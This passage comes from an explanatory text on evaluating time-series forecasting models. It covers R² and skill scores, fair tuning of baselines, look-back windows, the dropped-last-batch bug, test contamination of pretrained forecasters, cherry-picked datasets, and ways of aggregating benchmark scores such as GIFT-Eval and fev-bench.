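Chicco et al. also trained linear regression, a decision tree and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the records of 615 people in a hepatitis study and 2,111 in an obesity study. They shuffled the records and split them randomly into training and test data 100 times. On the hepatitis data, R² ranks the random forest first, while SMAPE and MAPE rank the decision tree first. They argue for the R² ranking partly because three of the six metrics share it, but those three are R², MSE and RMSE, which produce the same ranking by construction, so their agreement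 adds no evidence.

R² is easiest to justify on data such as shuffled patient records. The training and test patients come from the same population, so the training mean is close to the test mean, and a doctor without a model could use it as a constant forecast. An R² of 0.5 then means that the model halves the squared error of an uninformed guess. The same reading is reasonable for time series without trend or much carry-over from one step to the next, such as daily changes in a price, or sales that scatter around a fixed level.

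Chicco et al. do not test any time series forecasts, and their interpretation of R² does not hold when a series drifts. On a random walk of 600 steps, a model with an R² of 0.8 has a squared error 20 times that of the naive forecast, or an RMSE about 4.5 times as high. They also treat a negative R² as proof of a poor model, but the best possible forecast of the same walk from a fixed origin scores about −2. They do mention a version of the pooling problem, in which a model with a good overall R² can split into several local models with a low R².

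### Replacing the mean with a naive forecast

The remedy is to keep the form of R² and replace the mean of the test period with a forecast that someone could have made at the time. This is a skill score:

Skill = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the naive forecast

A perfect forecast scores 1, the naive forecast scores 0, and a worse forecast scores below 0. The ratio is the relative MSE, the squared counterpart of RelMAE. If a paper reports R² for both the model and the naive forecast on the same test set, a reader can calculate the skill without the data, because V cancels out:

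Skill = 1 − (1 − R² of the model) / (1 − R² of the naive forecast)

On the random walk of 600 steps, the model with an RMSE 5% above the naive forecast has an R² of 0.989 and a skill of −0.10. On the S&P 500, the skill is −0.03 for the best network, −0.06 for the best linear regression and −0.22 for the worst network, although all of them have a squared correlation above 0.99. The conversion can also reveal a real improvement that looks trivial in R². If the naive forecast has an R² of 0.990 and a model has 0.992, the model has 20% less squared error.

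For forecasts one step ahead, scoring the changes instead of the levels has nearly the same effect. The error is the same whether a model forecasts tomorrow's level or the change from today, but V becomes the variance of the changes, so the naive forecast, which predicts no change, has an R² of about 0.

Finance researchers use an out-of-sample R² to evaluate forecasts of returns, the percentage changes in prices. It has the usual form, but it compares each forecast with the average of past returns at the forecast origin, which an investor could have known. Sitaula and Opitz cite two 2008 studies that made this kind of comparison and reached different conclusions. Campbell and Thompson found modest predictability in stock returns, while Welch and Goyal found that many proposed predictors do no better than the historical average.

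The historical average can itself be too easy to beat. According to *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025), it often does worse than a forecast of zero because it is so noisy. For example, if daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and a true mean of 0.03%, an average of the last 60 returns typically misses the true mean by about 0.13%, while a forecast of zero misses it by 0.03%. A model that always forecasts zero would then have an out-of-sample R² of about 1.6% against the average, with no information about the future. With more than about 1,100 days of history, the average becomes harder to beat than zero if the true mean has not changed.

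The naive forecast can be a weak reference too. If a series varies around a fixed level with variance V and no correlation between neighbouring values, the naive forecast has an expected squared error of 2V, while a constant forecast at the mean has V. The constant forecast therefore has a skill of 0.5 against the naive forecast. For a stationary series, the naive forecast's one-step R² is 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values, so it beats the mean only if ρ exceeds 0.5.

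Skill on a seasonal series should be measured against a seasonal reference. In the canteen example, the model has a skill of 0.78 against the naive forecast but only 0.26 against the seasonal naive forecast. A river fed by melting snow rises and falls at about the same time every year. If this cycle accounts for 85% of the variance of its flow, repeating the average year gives an NSE of 0.85 without using any information about the current year. *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes* (Ruzzante et al., 2026) reports that models of such rivers can have a high NSE and still simulate the differences between years poorly.

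## Fair tuning and equal test conditions for the baselines

A new model may beat its baselines because it forecasts better, or because it had better settings, more inputs or an easier test. Small advantages like these can change the winner when scores are close. In the PhaseFormer table by Niu and colleagues, the best model leads the runner-up by at most 0.010 in MSE on each of the seven datasets.

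### Untuned baselines and copied scores

A neural network has hyperparameters, which its designers choose before training. Two examples are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the width (how many numbers represent each piece of the input). Authors have an obvious interest in tuning their own model and less interest in tuning its rivals. *CometNet* (2025), which introduces a network of that name, gives an idea of how much a rival can gain. Its authors tried four widths for each model and obtained these MSE scores:

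| Model | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometNet | 0.396 | **0.391** | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.595 | **0.474** |
| PatchMLP | 0.870 | 0.709 | 0.657 | **0.591** |
| iTransformer | 0.720 | 0.663 | **0.601** | 0.631 |

At a width of 128, CometNet's MSE is 0.232 lower than TimeMixer++'s. When each model uses its best width, the gap shrinks to 0.083. PatchMLP and TimeMixer++ both score best at the largest width in the table, so they might have improved further with a wider network.

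Simple baselines also gain from tuning. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take interventions into account, uses three regression models with default settings as baselines. It also tests 34 variants, for example with past values of the series as extra features, and the best ones raised the skill score against the naive forecast by 7 to 9 points. The paper does not accept these variants as valid baselines because they were chosen by their test scores, so some of the gain may be luck.

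Even a careful benchmark can treat its baselines unevenly. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* selects the forms of the classical methods ETS, ARIMA and Theta automatically, but fixes XGBoost, a decision-tree ensemble, at a depth of 6 and 1,000 trees. A baseline is also at a disadvantage when its training loss differs from the reported metric, for example when it is trained on squared error and scored on MAE.

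Copying a baseline's scores from an earlier paper avoids rerunning the model, but the earlier test may have used different conditions. In their position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) report that recent papers often copy scores without reproducing them. They tested the effect of one such condition, whether a model receives calendar features (information about the date and time of each step). The original iTransformer receives them and the original PatchTST does not. On solar power data, these original versions have MSEs of 0.197 and 0.225, a 12% lead for iTransformer. When both models receive the features, PatchTST scores 0.196 and the lead disappears. When neither does, iTransformer scores 0.221, less than 2% ahead.

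### One look-back window for every model

Many papers on long-term forecasting give every model the same look-back window, usually 96 steps. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this came about. DLinear, a simple linear model, used 336 steps, while the Transformers it was compared with used only 96. iTransformer later popularised 96 steps for all models, and subsequent papers often gave PatchTST a short window, although its designers had used 336 or 512 steps. The paper introducing another method, IRPA, tried windows of 480 to 3,600 steps for its own model but left every baseline at 96.

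A short window affects some models more than others. A channel-independent model forecasts each channel from that channel's own past, so it can get more information only from a longer window. A channel-dependent model can also use the other channels. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested six models on seven standard datasets, four of them in both channel-independent and channel-dependent versions. They tuned the window length as a hyperparameter with five options from 96 to 720 steps, ran 20 tuning trials for every combination of model, dataset and horizon, and chose the trial with the lowest validation error.

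The channel-independent models did best with a 96-step window in only 11% of cases, while the channel-dependent ones did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55%. With tuned windows, the channel-independent version of a model beat its channel-dependent version in 21 of 28 comparisons. The channel-independent PatchTST had the best average rank, 2.14 among ten variants. On the Weather dataset, the channel-dependent Crossformer clearly beats the channel-dependent TimeMixer at 96 steps but loses to it at 336. Abdelmalak and colleagues could not follow their own rule everywhere because some runs on Electricity and Traffic exceeded the available memory, so they took TimeMixer's tuned scores there from its original paper.

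Ait Yahia and colleagues measured the size of the effect on single models. They averaged the published runs of CycleNet, a linear model with a learned cycle, over the four usual horizons:

| Dataset | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.433 | **0.416** | 0.430 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | **0.157** |
| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | **0.406** |

On Traffic, the longest window lowers the MSE by 0.080, eight times the largest lead in the PhaseFormer table. Road traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, so a 96-hour window leaves out the same weekday of the previous week. On ETTh1 the middle window is best, so giving every model 720 steps is not enough to make the comparison fair.

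### Set-up differences credited to the architecture

A paper that proposes a new architecture usually credits it with any gain over the baselines. Moretti and colleagues argue that part of the gain often comes from other choices, which many papers treat as details of the code. One of these is whether the model shares its parameters across all series. A global model uses the same parameters for every series, while a hybrid model adds a few that belong to a single series, such as one household's typical daily pattern. They found that TimeMixer has such series-specific parameters in its normalisation step. The original iTransformer has none. They removed these parameters from TimeMixer and added some to iTransformer, and measured the MSE on Electricity at the 96-step horizon:

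| Series-specific parameters | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original designs | **0.151** | 0.154 |
| In both models | 0.151 | **0.139** |
| In neither model | 0.180 | **0.154** |

TimeMixer leads only in the original comparison, where it alone has series-specific parameters. Because the effect of these parameters varies by dataset, readers cannot correct a published table by subtracting a fixed amount. On Traffic, for example, adding them raised iTransformer's MSE from 0.409 to 0.435.

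Moretti and colleagues also replaced iTransformer's central component, the attention mechanism that lets it use one series to forecast another, with a simple feed-forward layer. The MSE barely changed on Electricity (0.149 against 0.148 with attention), Weather (0.171 for both) and Traffic (0.390 against 0.393), and it fell on the solar data from 0.208 to 0.194. In a separate comparison with equal inputs and tuning, plain networks came close to well-known models. A multilayer perceptron matched TimeMixer's MSE of 0.129 on Electricity, though PatchTST did better with 0.125. The lowest MSE on Weather (0.144) came from a linear regression fitted separately to each of the 21 channels, which measure different quantities. These experiments cover four datasets, three random seeds and a single horizon, so they are better evidence that set-up matters than that one model is best.

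The effect of normalisation can also be mistaken for the effect of architecture. Instance normalisation subtracts the mean of the look-back window, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast, which helps a model follow a series whose level drifts. *TimeRecipe* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) splits forecasting models into interchangeable modules and reports more than 10,000 experiments on different combinations. Instance normalisation generally improved accuracy on the long-term benchmarks but worsened it on PEMS, a California traffic dataset. PatchTST and iTransformer use it, but Informer and DLinear don't, so if iTransformer beats Informer on a drifting series, we can't tell from that comparison how much of the gain came from the architecture.

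In 92 of 102 test scenarios, Zhao and colleagues found a combination that beat the best existing model, with an average error reduction of 5.4%. Their search covered over 100 architectures, so picking the best one after the search probably accounts for some of that reduction.

In response to the objection that better datasets and equal tuning would be enough to fix the problem, Moretti and colleagues agree that both are necessary but point out that a fair comparison of two complete models still does not show which component made the difference. This is the main question for a researcher deciding what to build next, though it hardly matters to an electricity company that only needs the more accurate model.

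### The dropped last batch and reported model sizes

Programs usually compute test errors in batches, groups of test windows that the model processes together. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete. The code published with Informer contained a setting, "drop last", that discarded this batch during testing, so the test result depended on the batch size. Many later projects copied the code and have the same problem.

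The ETTh1 test set has 2,785 windows at the 96-step horizon:

| Batch size | Complete batches | Windows scored | Windows discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 87 | 2,784 | 1 |
| 256 | 10 | 2,560 | 225 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 737 |

The discarded windows come from the end of the test period, which is furthest from the training data. Suppose a model has an MSE of 0.36 on the first 2,048 windows and 0.48 on the last 737. With a batch size of 32 its reported MSE is 0.392, and with 1,024 it is 0.360, although the forecasts are identical. *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced the small model of that name, reports that the fault made results on ETTh1 and ETTh2 look considerably better at large batch sizes and had little effect on other datasets. The paper gives results from experiments repeated with corrected code, and takes the baseline scores from another group's rerun with the corrected test.

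In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the code of sixteen forecasting projects. Nine kept every test window. Six still dropped the last test batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN, xPatch and RTSF, the code for a linear model that was last updated before the fault was discovered. S-Mamba had the same setting but tested one window at a time, so it lost nothing. xPatch keeps the fault deliberately so that its default results match published baselines, and it refers readers to separate results without the fault. The sixteen projects were hand-picked, so they do not show how common the fault is in the field.

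The audit also counted parameters, because many recent papers argue that their model is nearly as accurate as a much larger one. Where Ait Yahia and colleagues knew the exact configuration, their counts matched the published ones. But different papers gave very different sizes for the same baseline. For FITS on Electricity, one paper reports 462 parameters and another reports 133,600, which is 289 times as many. Their different horizons explain less than a factor of two of this gap. Other causes include whether a complex number is counted as one parameter or two, but the papers don't state which convention they used.

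These gaps can reverse a comparison. In the PhaseFormer paper, SparseTSF has about 4,500 parameters on Electricity at the 96-step horizon, and PhaseFormer has about 1,200. Using the default hourly settings in each project's code, Ait Yahia and colleagues counted 145 parameters for SparseTSF and 1,716 for PhaseFormer. They could not determine which PhaseFormer configuration produced its accuracy on Traffic, where the possible sizes range from about 1,200 to 276,000 parameters. The broader claim still holds, since the small models are at least 75 times smaller than the Transformers on any of these counts.

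### The best of many runs

Neural networks start training from random parameter values, so repeated runs of the same configuration give different scores. In the S&P 500 comparison by Sitaula and Opitz, every network had a worse average RMSE over 30 runs than the naive forecast's 53.16, but the best of the 180 runs with a one-layer RNN scored 52.99. Reporting only that run would make the RNN appear to beat the naive forecast, although its six configurations averaged between 56.16 and 58.79.

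If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of 30 about 2.0. The most accurate one-layer LSTM in the study had a mean RMSE of 54.06 and a standard deviation of 0.56. On this assumption, its best run out of 30 would score about 52.9 and beat the naive forecast, although its typical run is 0.9 points worse than that forecast. The gain from reporting the best run grows with the standard deviation, so this practice favours models whose training is unstable. Sitaula and Opitz put the usual gain at 1 to 3 index points.

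They describe two other practices that make stock forecasts look good, leaving out the naive forecast and smoothing the actual prices before scoring. Smoothing can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points because the model no longer has to predict the noise. They estimate that the three practices together can turn an RMSE of about 55 into a reported 34, and most of that drop must come from the smoothing. They also averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs and of ten three-layer RNNs, which gave RMSEs of 53.90 and 53.71. Neither average differed significantly from the naive forecast in a Diebold–Mariano test.

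Choosing hyperparameters by their test scores is a broader version of the same practice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. For each search they drew 30 random configurations, including the random seed, and compared the one that was best on validation data with the one that was best on test data. Choosing on test data raised the reported accuracy on all five benchmarks, but the gain was usually small compared with the variation from other sources of randomness, such as the data split. When they tuned every model on test data, the ranking hardly changed. They consider a comparison unfair if only some of the models were tuned this way.

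Their result may not carry over to forecasting, because they drew validation and test data at random from the same pool, which makes the two similar. In forecasting, the validation period comes before the test period and can differ a lot from it. On the Exchange dataset, Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear model for the 720-step horizon and used validation data to choose a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. Their original range of penalties gave a test MSE of 0.916. When they widened the range, a stronger penalty did best on the validation data, but the test MSE rose to 1.10. A researcher who had looked at the test scores would have kept the weaker penalty and reported a 17% lower MSE.

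### Leaving out the seasonal naive forecast

Suppose a paper compares a new model with two neural baselines on a bakery's daily sales, an office building's hourly electricity use and a bus line's daily passengers. The numbers are invented. R² follows from the RMSE and the standard deviation of the test values, which is 50 loaves for the bakery, 20 kilowatt-hours for the building and 250 passengers for the bus line.

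| Dataset | Metric | Baseline A | Baseline B | New model | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | MAE | 24 | 22 | 20 | **16** |
| | RMSE | 30 | 28 | 25 | **20** |
| | SMAPE | 12% | 11% | 10% | **8%** |
| | R² | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 | **0.84** |
| Office | MAE | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | **4.5** |
| | RMSE | 10 | 9 | 8 | **6** |
| | SMAPE | 17% | 15% | 13% | **10%** |
| | R² | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | **0.91** |
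| Bus line | MAE | 95 | 88 | 80 | **62** |
| | RMSE | 120 | 110 | 100 | **80** |
| | SMAPE | 10% | 9% | 8% | **6%** |
| | R² | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 | **0.90** |

Without the last column, the new model has the lowest RMSE in all twelve rows, 9% to 11% below that of the better baseline. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a week earlier, has an RMSE 20% to 25% below the new model's. This could easily happen if all three networks had a look-back window of four days, because none of them would see the same weekday of the previous week. Comparing the networks only with one another would not reveal the problem.

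On real benchmarks, including a naive forecast in the results table can also support the case for a new model. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, papers on the standard long-term datasets almost never report one, and they recommend adding it to every table. They compared naive forecasts with linear models fitted under one protocol. On the seven datasets with a daily cycle, the linear models had an MSE 21% to 68% lower, which shows that they learn more than a copy of the previous day. On Exchange, which has no stable cycle, repeating the last value beat every linear model, with an MSE of 0.081 against 0.084 for the best of them at the 96-step horizon, and 0.810 against 0.916 at 720 steps.

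Their seasonal naive forecast repeats the previous day even on Electricity and Traffic, which also have a weekly cycle, so it predicts Friday's rush hour for Saturday. Repeating the previous week would probably make the baseline harder to beat, so authors should choose the seasonal period as carefully as any other setting.

### Pretrained models and test data they may have seen

Developers train a pretrained forecasting model, such as Chronos or TimesFM, once on a large collection of series, and users apply it to new series without fitting it. Because these collections come from the same public archives as many benchmarks, the model's training data may include the test series.

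According to *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, a model's accuracy on a dataset is inflated if it has trained on the test portion. If it has trained only on the earlier portion, its developers still can't claim that it forecasts an unfamiliar series. The benchmark asks developers to report any overlap because detecting it automatically is still an unsolved problem. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tries to detect overlap by briefly training a model further on a dataset and observing how it adapts. Across six models and 187 datasets, this gave a stronger signal of overlap than methods based only on the size of the model's errors.

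It is less clear how much such overlap improves a score. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that researchers have found a significant effect of seen test data only in isolated cases. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* tests this with daily rainfall records from American gauges. It confirms day by day that some records were in the training data of Chronos, and compares them with records from nearby gauges in the same network and years that were not. Four Chronos models of different sizes forecast the gauges they had seen slightly worse. After an adjustment for difficulty, the data are compatible with an advantage of at most 5.2% of the models' training loss from having seen a gauge, or 5.7% if neighbouring gauges count as one unit.

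The authors then planted exact copies of test windows in the training data and continued training models from four families. Most began to forecast the copies measurably better after 8 to 80 exposures, while Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos was originally trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once, which would explain why the first experiment found so little. A small dataset that a developer repeats many times during training could have a larger effect. The study covers only rainfall and measures the model's own training loss, so it does not establish how much RMSE or MAE could change.

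Older experiments found larger differences, but they compared whole training collections and reported no confidence intervals. When Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without their benchmark's training data, the original scored better on most of the affected datasets. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer with and without series correlated with the test data over the same period, and its error changed by about 12% on average.

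*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* recommends testing only on data from after a model's training period. This ensures that the model has not trained on the test data, but the scores cannot be compared directly with scores on older data. In the rainfall study, records from June 2024 onwards were easier to forecast than older records from the same pool of gauges, and the difference was about twice the gap between seen and unseen gauges.

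A control group helps detect contamination. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) splits its test period at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models. It also tests two pretrained forecasters whose training data rule out leakage in both periods. Their results changed by less than 2% between the periods, so a much larger change in a language model's score would suggest contamination. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note in their paper's title that a later test set is not a new domain. A model trained on years of Danish electricity prices has already learned from the Danish market, even if the test begins after its training ended.

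### The case for identical settings

Some researchers would address most of these concerns by giving every model the same look-back window, learning rate and training time. This rule takes little work to apply, is easy to check, and prevents authors from tuning their own model more carefully than the baselines.

*CometNet* also makes it possible to test this rule, because its authors ran all four models at each of four learning rates. Every row of the table follows the rule exactly:

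| Learning rate | CometNet | PatchMLP | iTransformer | TimeMixer++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.398 | 0.583 | 0.636 | 0.726 |
| 0.001 | 0.402 | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.603 |
| 0.0005 | 0.396 | 0.581 | 0.623 | 0.535 |
| 0.0001 | 0.391 | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.474 |

CometNet ranks first at every learning rate tested, but the size of its lead varies. Among its three rivals, TimeMixer++ is the worst at the highest learning rate and the best at the lowest. The choice of a common learning rate therefore affects how the rivals rank, and authors are likely to choose one that works for their own model. A common window of 96 steps likewise affects how channel-independent models rank.

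Identical settings are right for some questions. If a new electricity meter has recorded only four days of data, every model is limited to 96 hours, and Abdelmalak and colleagues generally recommend channel-dependent models in such cases. When Moretti and colleagues replaced iTransformer's attention, they had to keep everything else the same to isolate the effect of that change.

When ranking complete models, it makes more sense to tune each one separately than to give them all the same settings. Each model gets the same data, the same available inputs and the same number of tuning trials, and its settings are chosen on validation data. When Brigato and colleagues retuned long-term forecasters on equal terms, no architecture performed significantly better than the rest. Ait Yahia and colleagues suggest reporting two scores for each model, one with a common look-back window and one with whichever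 window of 96, 336 or 720 steps works best for that model.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials is not perfectly fair either, because twenty trials cover a linear model's few settings more thoroughly than the nine settings that Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned for Crossformer. Authors can check whether this matters by continuing the search for the closest competing model and reporting whether its validation error is still falling.

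## Choice of datasets and averaging over them

Even when models are tuned fairly, researchers' choice of datasets and their method for combining the scores can each change which model ranks best overall.

### Small selections of datasets

Papers that introduce forecasting models typically test them on three to six datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2025) compared 13 models on 13 public datasets to measure how much the choice of datasets matters. The models ranged from classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing to neural networks such as Informer and N-HiTS. The datasets included series from the M3, M4 and M5 forecasting competitions, tourism and road traffic data, and ETT.

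Roque and colleagues ranked the models by SMAPE on all 13 datasets and then on subsets of them. For each model, they looked for subsets on which it ranked first or in the top three.

| Datasets in the comparison | Models that can come first | Models that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

With six datasets, 10 of the 13 models could still reach the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of wrongly naming a model as the best by about 40%. If that estimate refers to the number of models that can come first, about four of the 13 could still come first with six datasets.

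The percentages describe what an author could achieve by searching for a favourable selection. There are 715 ways to choose four of the thirteen datasets, and a model counts as a possible winner if it comes first in at least one of these selections. A researcher who picks four datasets at random will therefore name the wrong winner less often than the table might suggest.

Roque and colleagues use the term cherry-picking for random choices of datasets as well as deliberate ones, because a small selection can be unrepresentative even when nobody intends to mislead. For example, a team that develops its model on the ETT data will tend to keep the design ideas that work there and then report ETT scores in its paper.

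The choice of datasets affected the ranks of recent neural networks more than those of classical methods. Roque and colleagues used only SMAPE, so some of the changes in rank may come from datasets with many values near zero, such as the M5 retail sales.

### Four ETT datasets from two transformers

A table can also contain fewer independent tests than it has rows. Most comparisons of long-term forecasts list ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2 as four datasets, but *CombinationTS* (2026) notes that they come from two electricity transformers. ETTh1 and ETTm1 come from one, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 come from the other.

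The 15-minute data are the originals. *ETSformer* (2022) describes the hourly sets as aggregated versions of them, which explains why ETTm1 has exactly four times as many time steps as ETTh1. According to the description on OpenML, an online collection of datasets, the hourly variants are meant "for fast development".

The common protocol also splits both versions at the same dates. If a transformer's load shifts during the four test months, a model that handles the shift well will score better on both the hourly and the 15-minute dataset. The two transformers are not fully independent either, because both are in the same Chinese province and were recorded over the same two years.

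The hourly and 15-minute versions still test different things. A horizon of 96 steps covers four days of hourly data but only one day of 15-minute data. Using both shows how a model performs over different lengths of time, but gives little information about how it would do on a third transformer.

The ETT datasets also get a large weight in any average over rows. The table below averages the MSE scores that Niu and colleagues published for PhaseFormer and five baselines.

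| Model | Four ETT datasets | Weather, Electricity and Traffic | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseFormer | **0.336** | **0.256** | **0.302** |
| PatchTST | 0.342 | 0.262 | 0.308 |
| TimeBase | 0.339 | 0.271 | 0.310 |
| SparseTSF | 0.341 | 0.275 | 0.313 |
| FITS | 0.349 | 0.274 | 0.317 |
| iTransformer | 0.373 | 0.268 | 0.328 |

PhaseFormer leads in every column, but the order of the other models changes. iTransformer is last on the ETT datasets and third on the other three. It is also last overall, because ETT makes up four of the seven rows. Those four rows cover 14 channels from two electricity transformers and get 57% of the weight, while Traffic, with 862 road sensors, gets 14%. Averaging the four ETT scores into one first reduces iTransformer's gap behind FITS from 0.011 to 0.001.

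Larger benchmarks reduce the problem. *fev-bench*, by Shchur and colleagues, also uses data from the two transformers, at intervals of 15 minutes, an hour, a day and a week, but these make up only 4 of its 100 tasks. It avoids testing models on the same data at several horizons, which Shchur and colleagues say produces correlated tasks that add little insight.

### Ways to combine the scores

Davydenko and Fildes argue for averaging error ratios across series with the geometric mean, and their argument also applies to datasets. If model A halves model B's error on one dataset and doubles it on another, the ratios of A's error to B's are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes A look 25% worse than B, but dividing B's errors by A's instead would make B look 25% worse than A. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

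| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error divided by B's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B's error divided by A's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean makes whichever model is not the baseline look 25% worse, while the geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

This holds in general because the geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. If G(a) is the geometric mean of model A's errors over all datasets, and G(b) is that of the baseline's errors, then

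G(a/b) = G(a) / G(b)

Every model's score is divided by the same G(b), so changing the baseline multiplies all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

A researcher can also compare models by rank, ignoring the size of the errors. A model's average rank is its mean position over all datasets, and its win count is the number of datasets on which it comes first. The invented scores below are errors divided by a naive baseline's error, so lower is better.

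| Model | Data 1 | Data 2 | Data 3 | Data 4 | Wins | Average rank | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.10 | **2** | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 | **2.0** | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.74 | **0.63** |
| S | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1 | 2.5 | **0.73** | 0.70 |

Each way of combining the scores puts a different model first. P has the most wins, although it does worse than the baseline on half of the datasets. Q has the best average rank because it is second on every dataset. R has the best geometric mean because of a single dataset, on which it cuts the baseline's error by 80%. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so lowering a score from 0.4 to 0.2 helps as much as lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4. In the arithmetic mean, the first change helps only half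 as much, and S is slightly ahead.

Ranks and win counts also depend on which other models are compared. If model X beats model Y on three of five datasets and Y beats X on the other two, their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Adding a model Z that is worse than both on the first three datasets and between them on the last two changes X's average rank to 1.8 and leaves Y's at 1.6. Y then overtakes X even though neither model's forecasts have changed. Including two similar models lowers their win counts, because they split the wins that one of them would have had alone.

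The best way to aggregate results across datasets depends on what the comparison is for. If all errors are in the same unit and matter equally, the arithmetic mean of the raw errors measures their overall impact. For choosing a model to use on an unfamiliar dataset, the geometric mean estimates the typical proportional gain over a baseline, and the average rank shows how consistently the model beats the others. A win count mainly shows which models are sometimes the best. On Synthefy's *MUSEval Leaderboard*, which ranks models by their number of first places on MAPE, exponential smoothing led in late 2025 with 20 of 83 datasets, although its average MAPE was 116%.

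### How GIFT-Eval and fev-bench combine scores

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced *GIFT-Eval*, now a standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models. Its 23 datasets yield 97 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon. For each configuration, they divided each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. They also ranked the models within each configuration and averaged the ranks, so that no single dataset could skew the result.

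Relative scores and average ranks can put different models first, even on the same metric. Aksu and colleagues scored models by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a whole distribution. On economic and financial series, TimesFM had the lowest CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast, 0.729 against 0.736 for the largest Moirai model, but that model had the better average rank, 3.17 against 4.83.

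The winner also depends on which horizons a benchmark includes. The largest Moirai model had the best average rank on short horizons, while PatchTST, trained separately on each dataset, had the best on medium and long ones.

Averaging over configurations also gives very different weights from averaging over series. Economic and financial data make up 69% of the series in GIFT-Eval but only 6 of its 97 configurations, while energy data make up 1.4% of the series and 32 of the configurations. Either weighting is valid, but a paper should state which one it uses. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses both. It weights datasets by size on a collection of forecasting competitions, and takes the geometric mean of ratios to the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval. The competition collection has just over 100,000 series, about 95,000 of which are M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly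 series, so M4 largely determines that average if size means the number of series.

GIFT-Eval has changed its averaging method since 2024. According to *t₀* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecasting model, the overall score is now the geometric mean of the ratios over the 97 configurations. The leaderboard's Hugging Face page also lets viewers sort models by average rank on either MASE or CRPS. The *t₀* model is sixth by CRPS and would be 12th by MASE.

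*TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) gives a snapshot of the leaderboard from 14 September 2026. Its system, which selects among several pretrained models and fine-tuned versions of them, came third of 130 entries by average MASE rank and eighth by average rank on a probabilistic metric. The leading entry had an average MASE rank of 14.9, so even the best system was typically behind about a dozen others on a given configuration.

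On such a crowded leaderboard, small gains in accuracy can move a model many places. Thierry and Rochet compared their full system with a simpler version that had no specialised models. The two were identical on 27 configurations, and on the other 70 the full system improved MASE by a median of 2.0%. This was enough to improve the overall average rank from 38.0 to 19.4. A reader who saw only the ranks might expect a much larger difference in accuracy.

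*fev-bench* reports two summaries side by side. The average win rate is the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win. For M models it follows directly from the average rank:

Win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

On the GIFT-Eval snapshot, the leader's average rank of 14.9 among 130 entries corresponds to a win rate of about 89%. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo ratings also give the same order as win rates if every model has run on every task. A paper that reports average rank, win rate and Elo therefore reports the same ranking three times.

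The skill score measures the size of the gains. It is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios between a model's error and that of the seasonal naive forecast, so a score of 0.30 means an error 30% lower than the baseline's. The table shows the six models with the highest win rates on MASE.

| Model | Win rate | Place by win rate | Skill score | Place by skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 1 | 35.5% | 1 |
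| TiRex | 77.0% | 2 | 30.0% | 3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 3 | 30.2% | 2 |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 4 | 27.8% | 6 |
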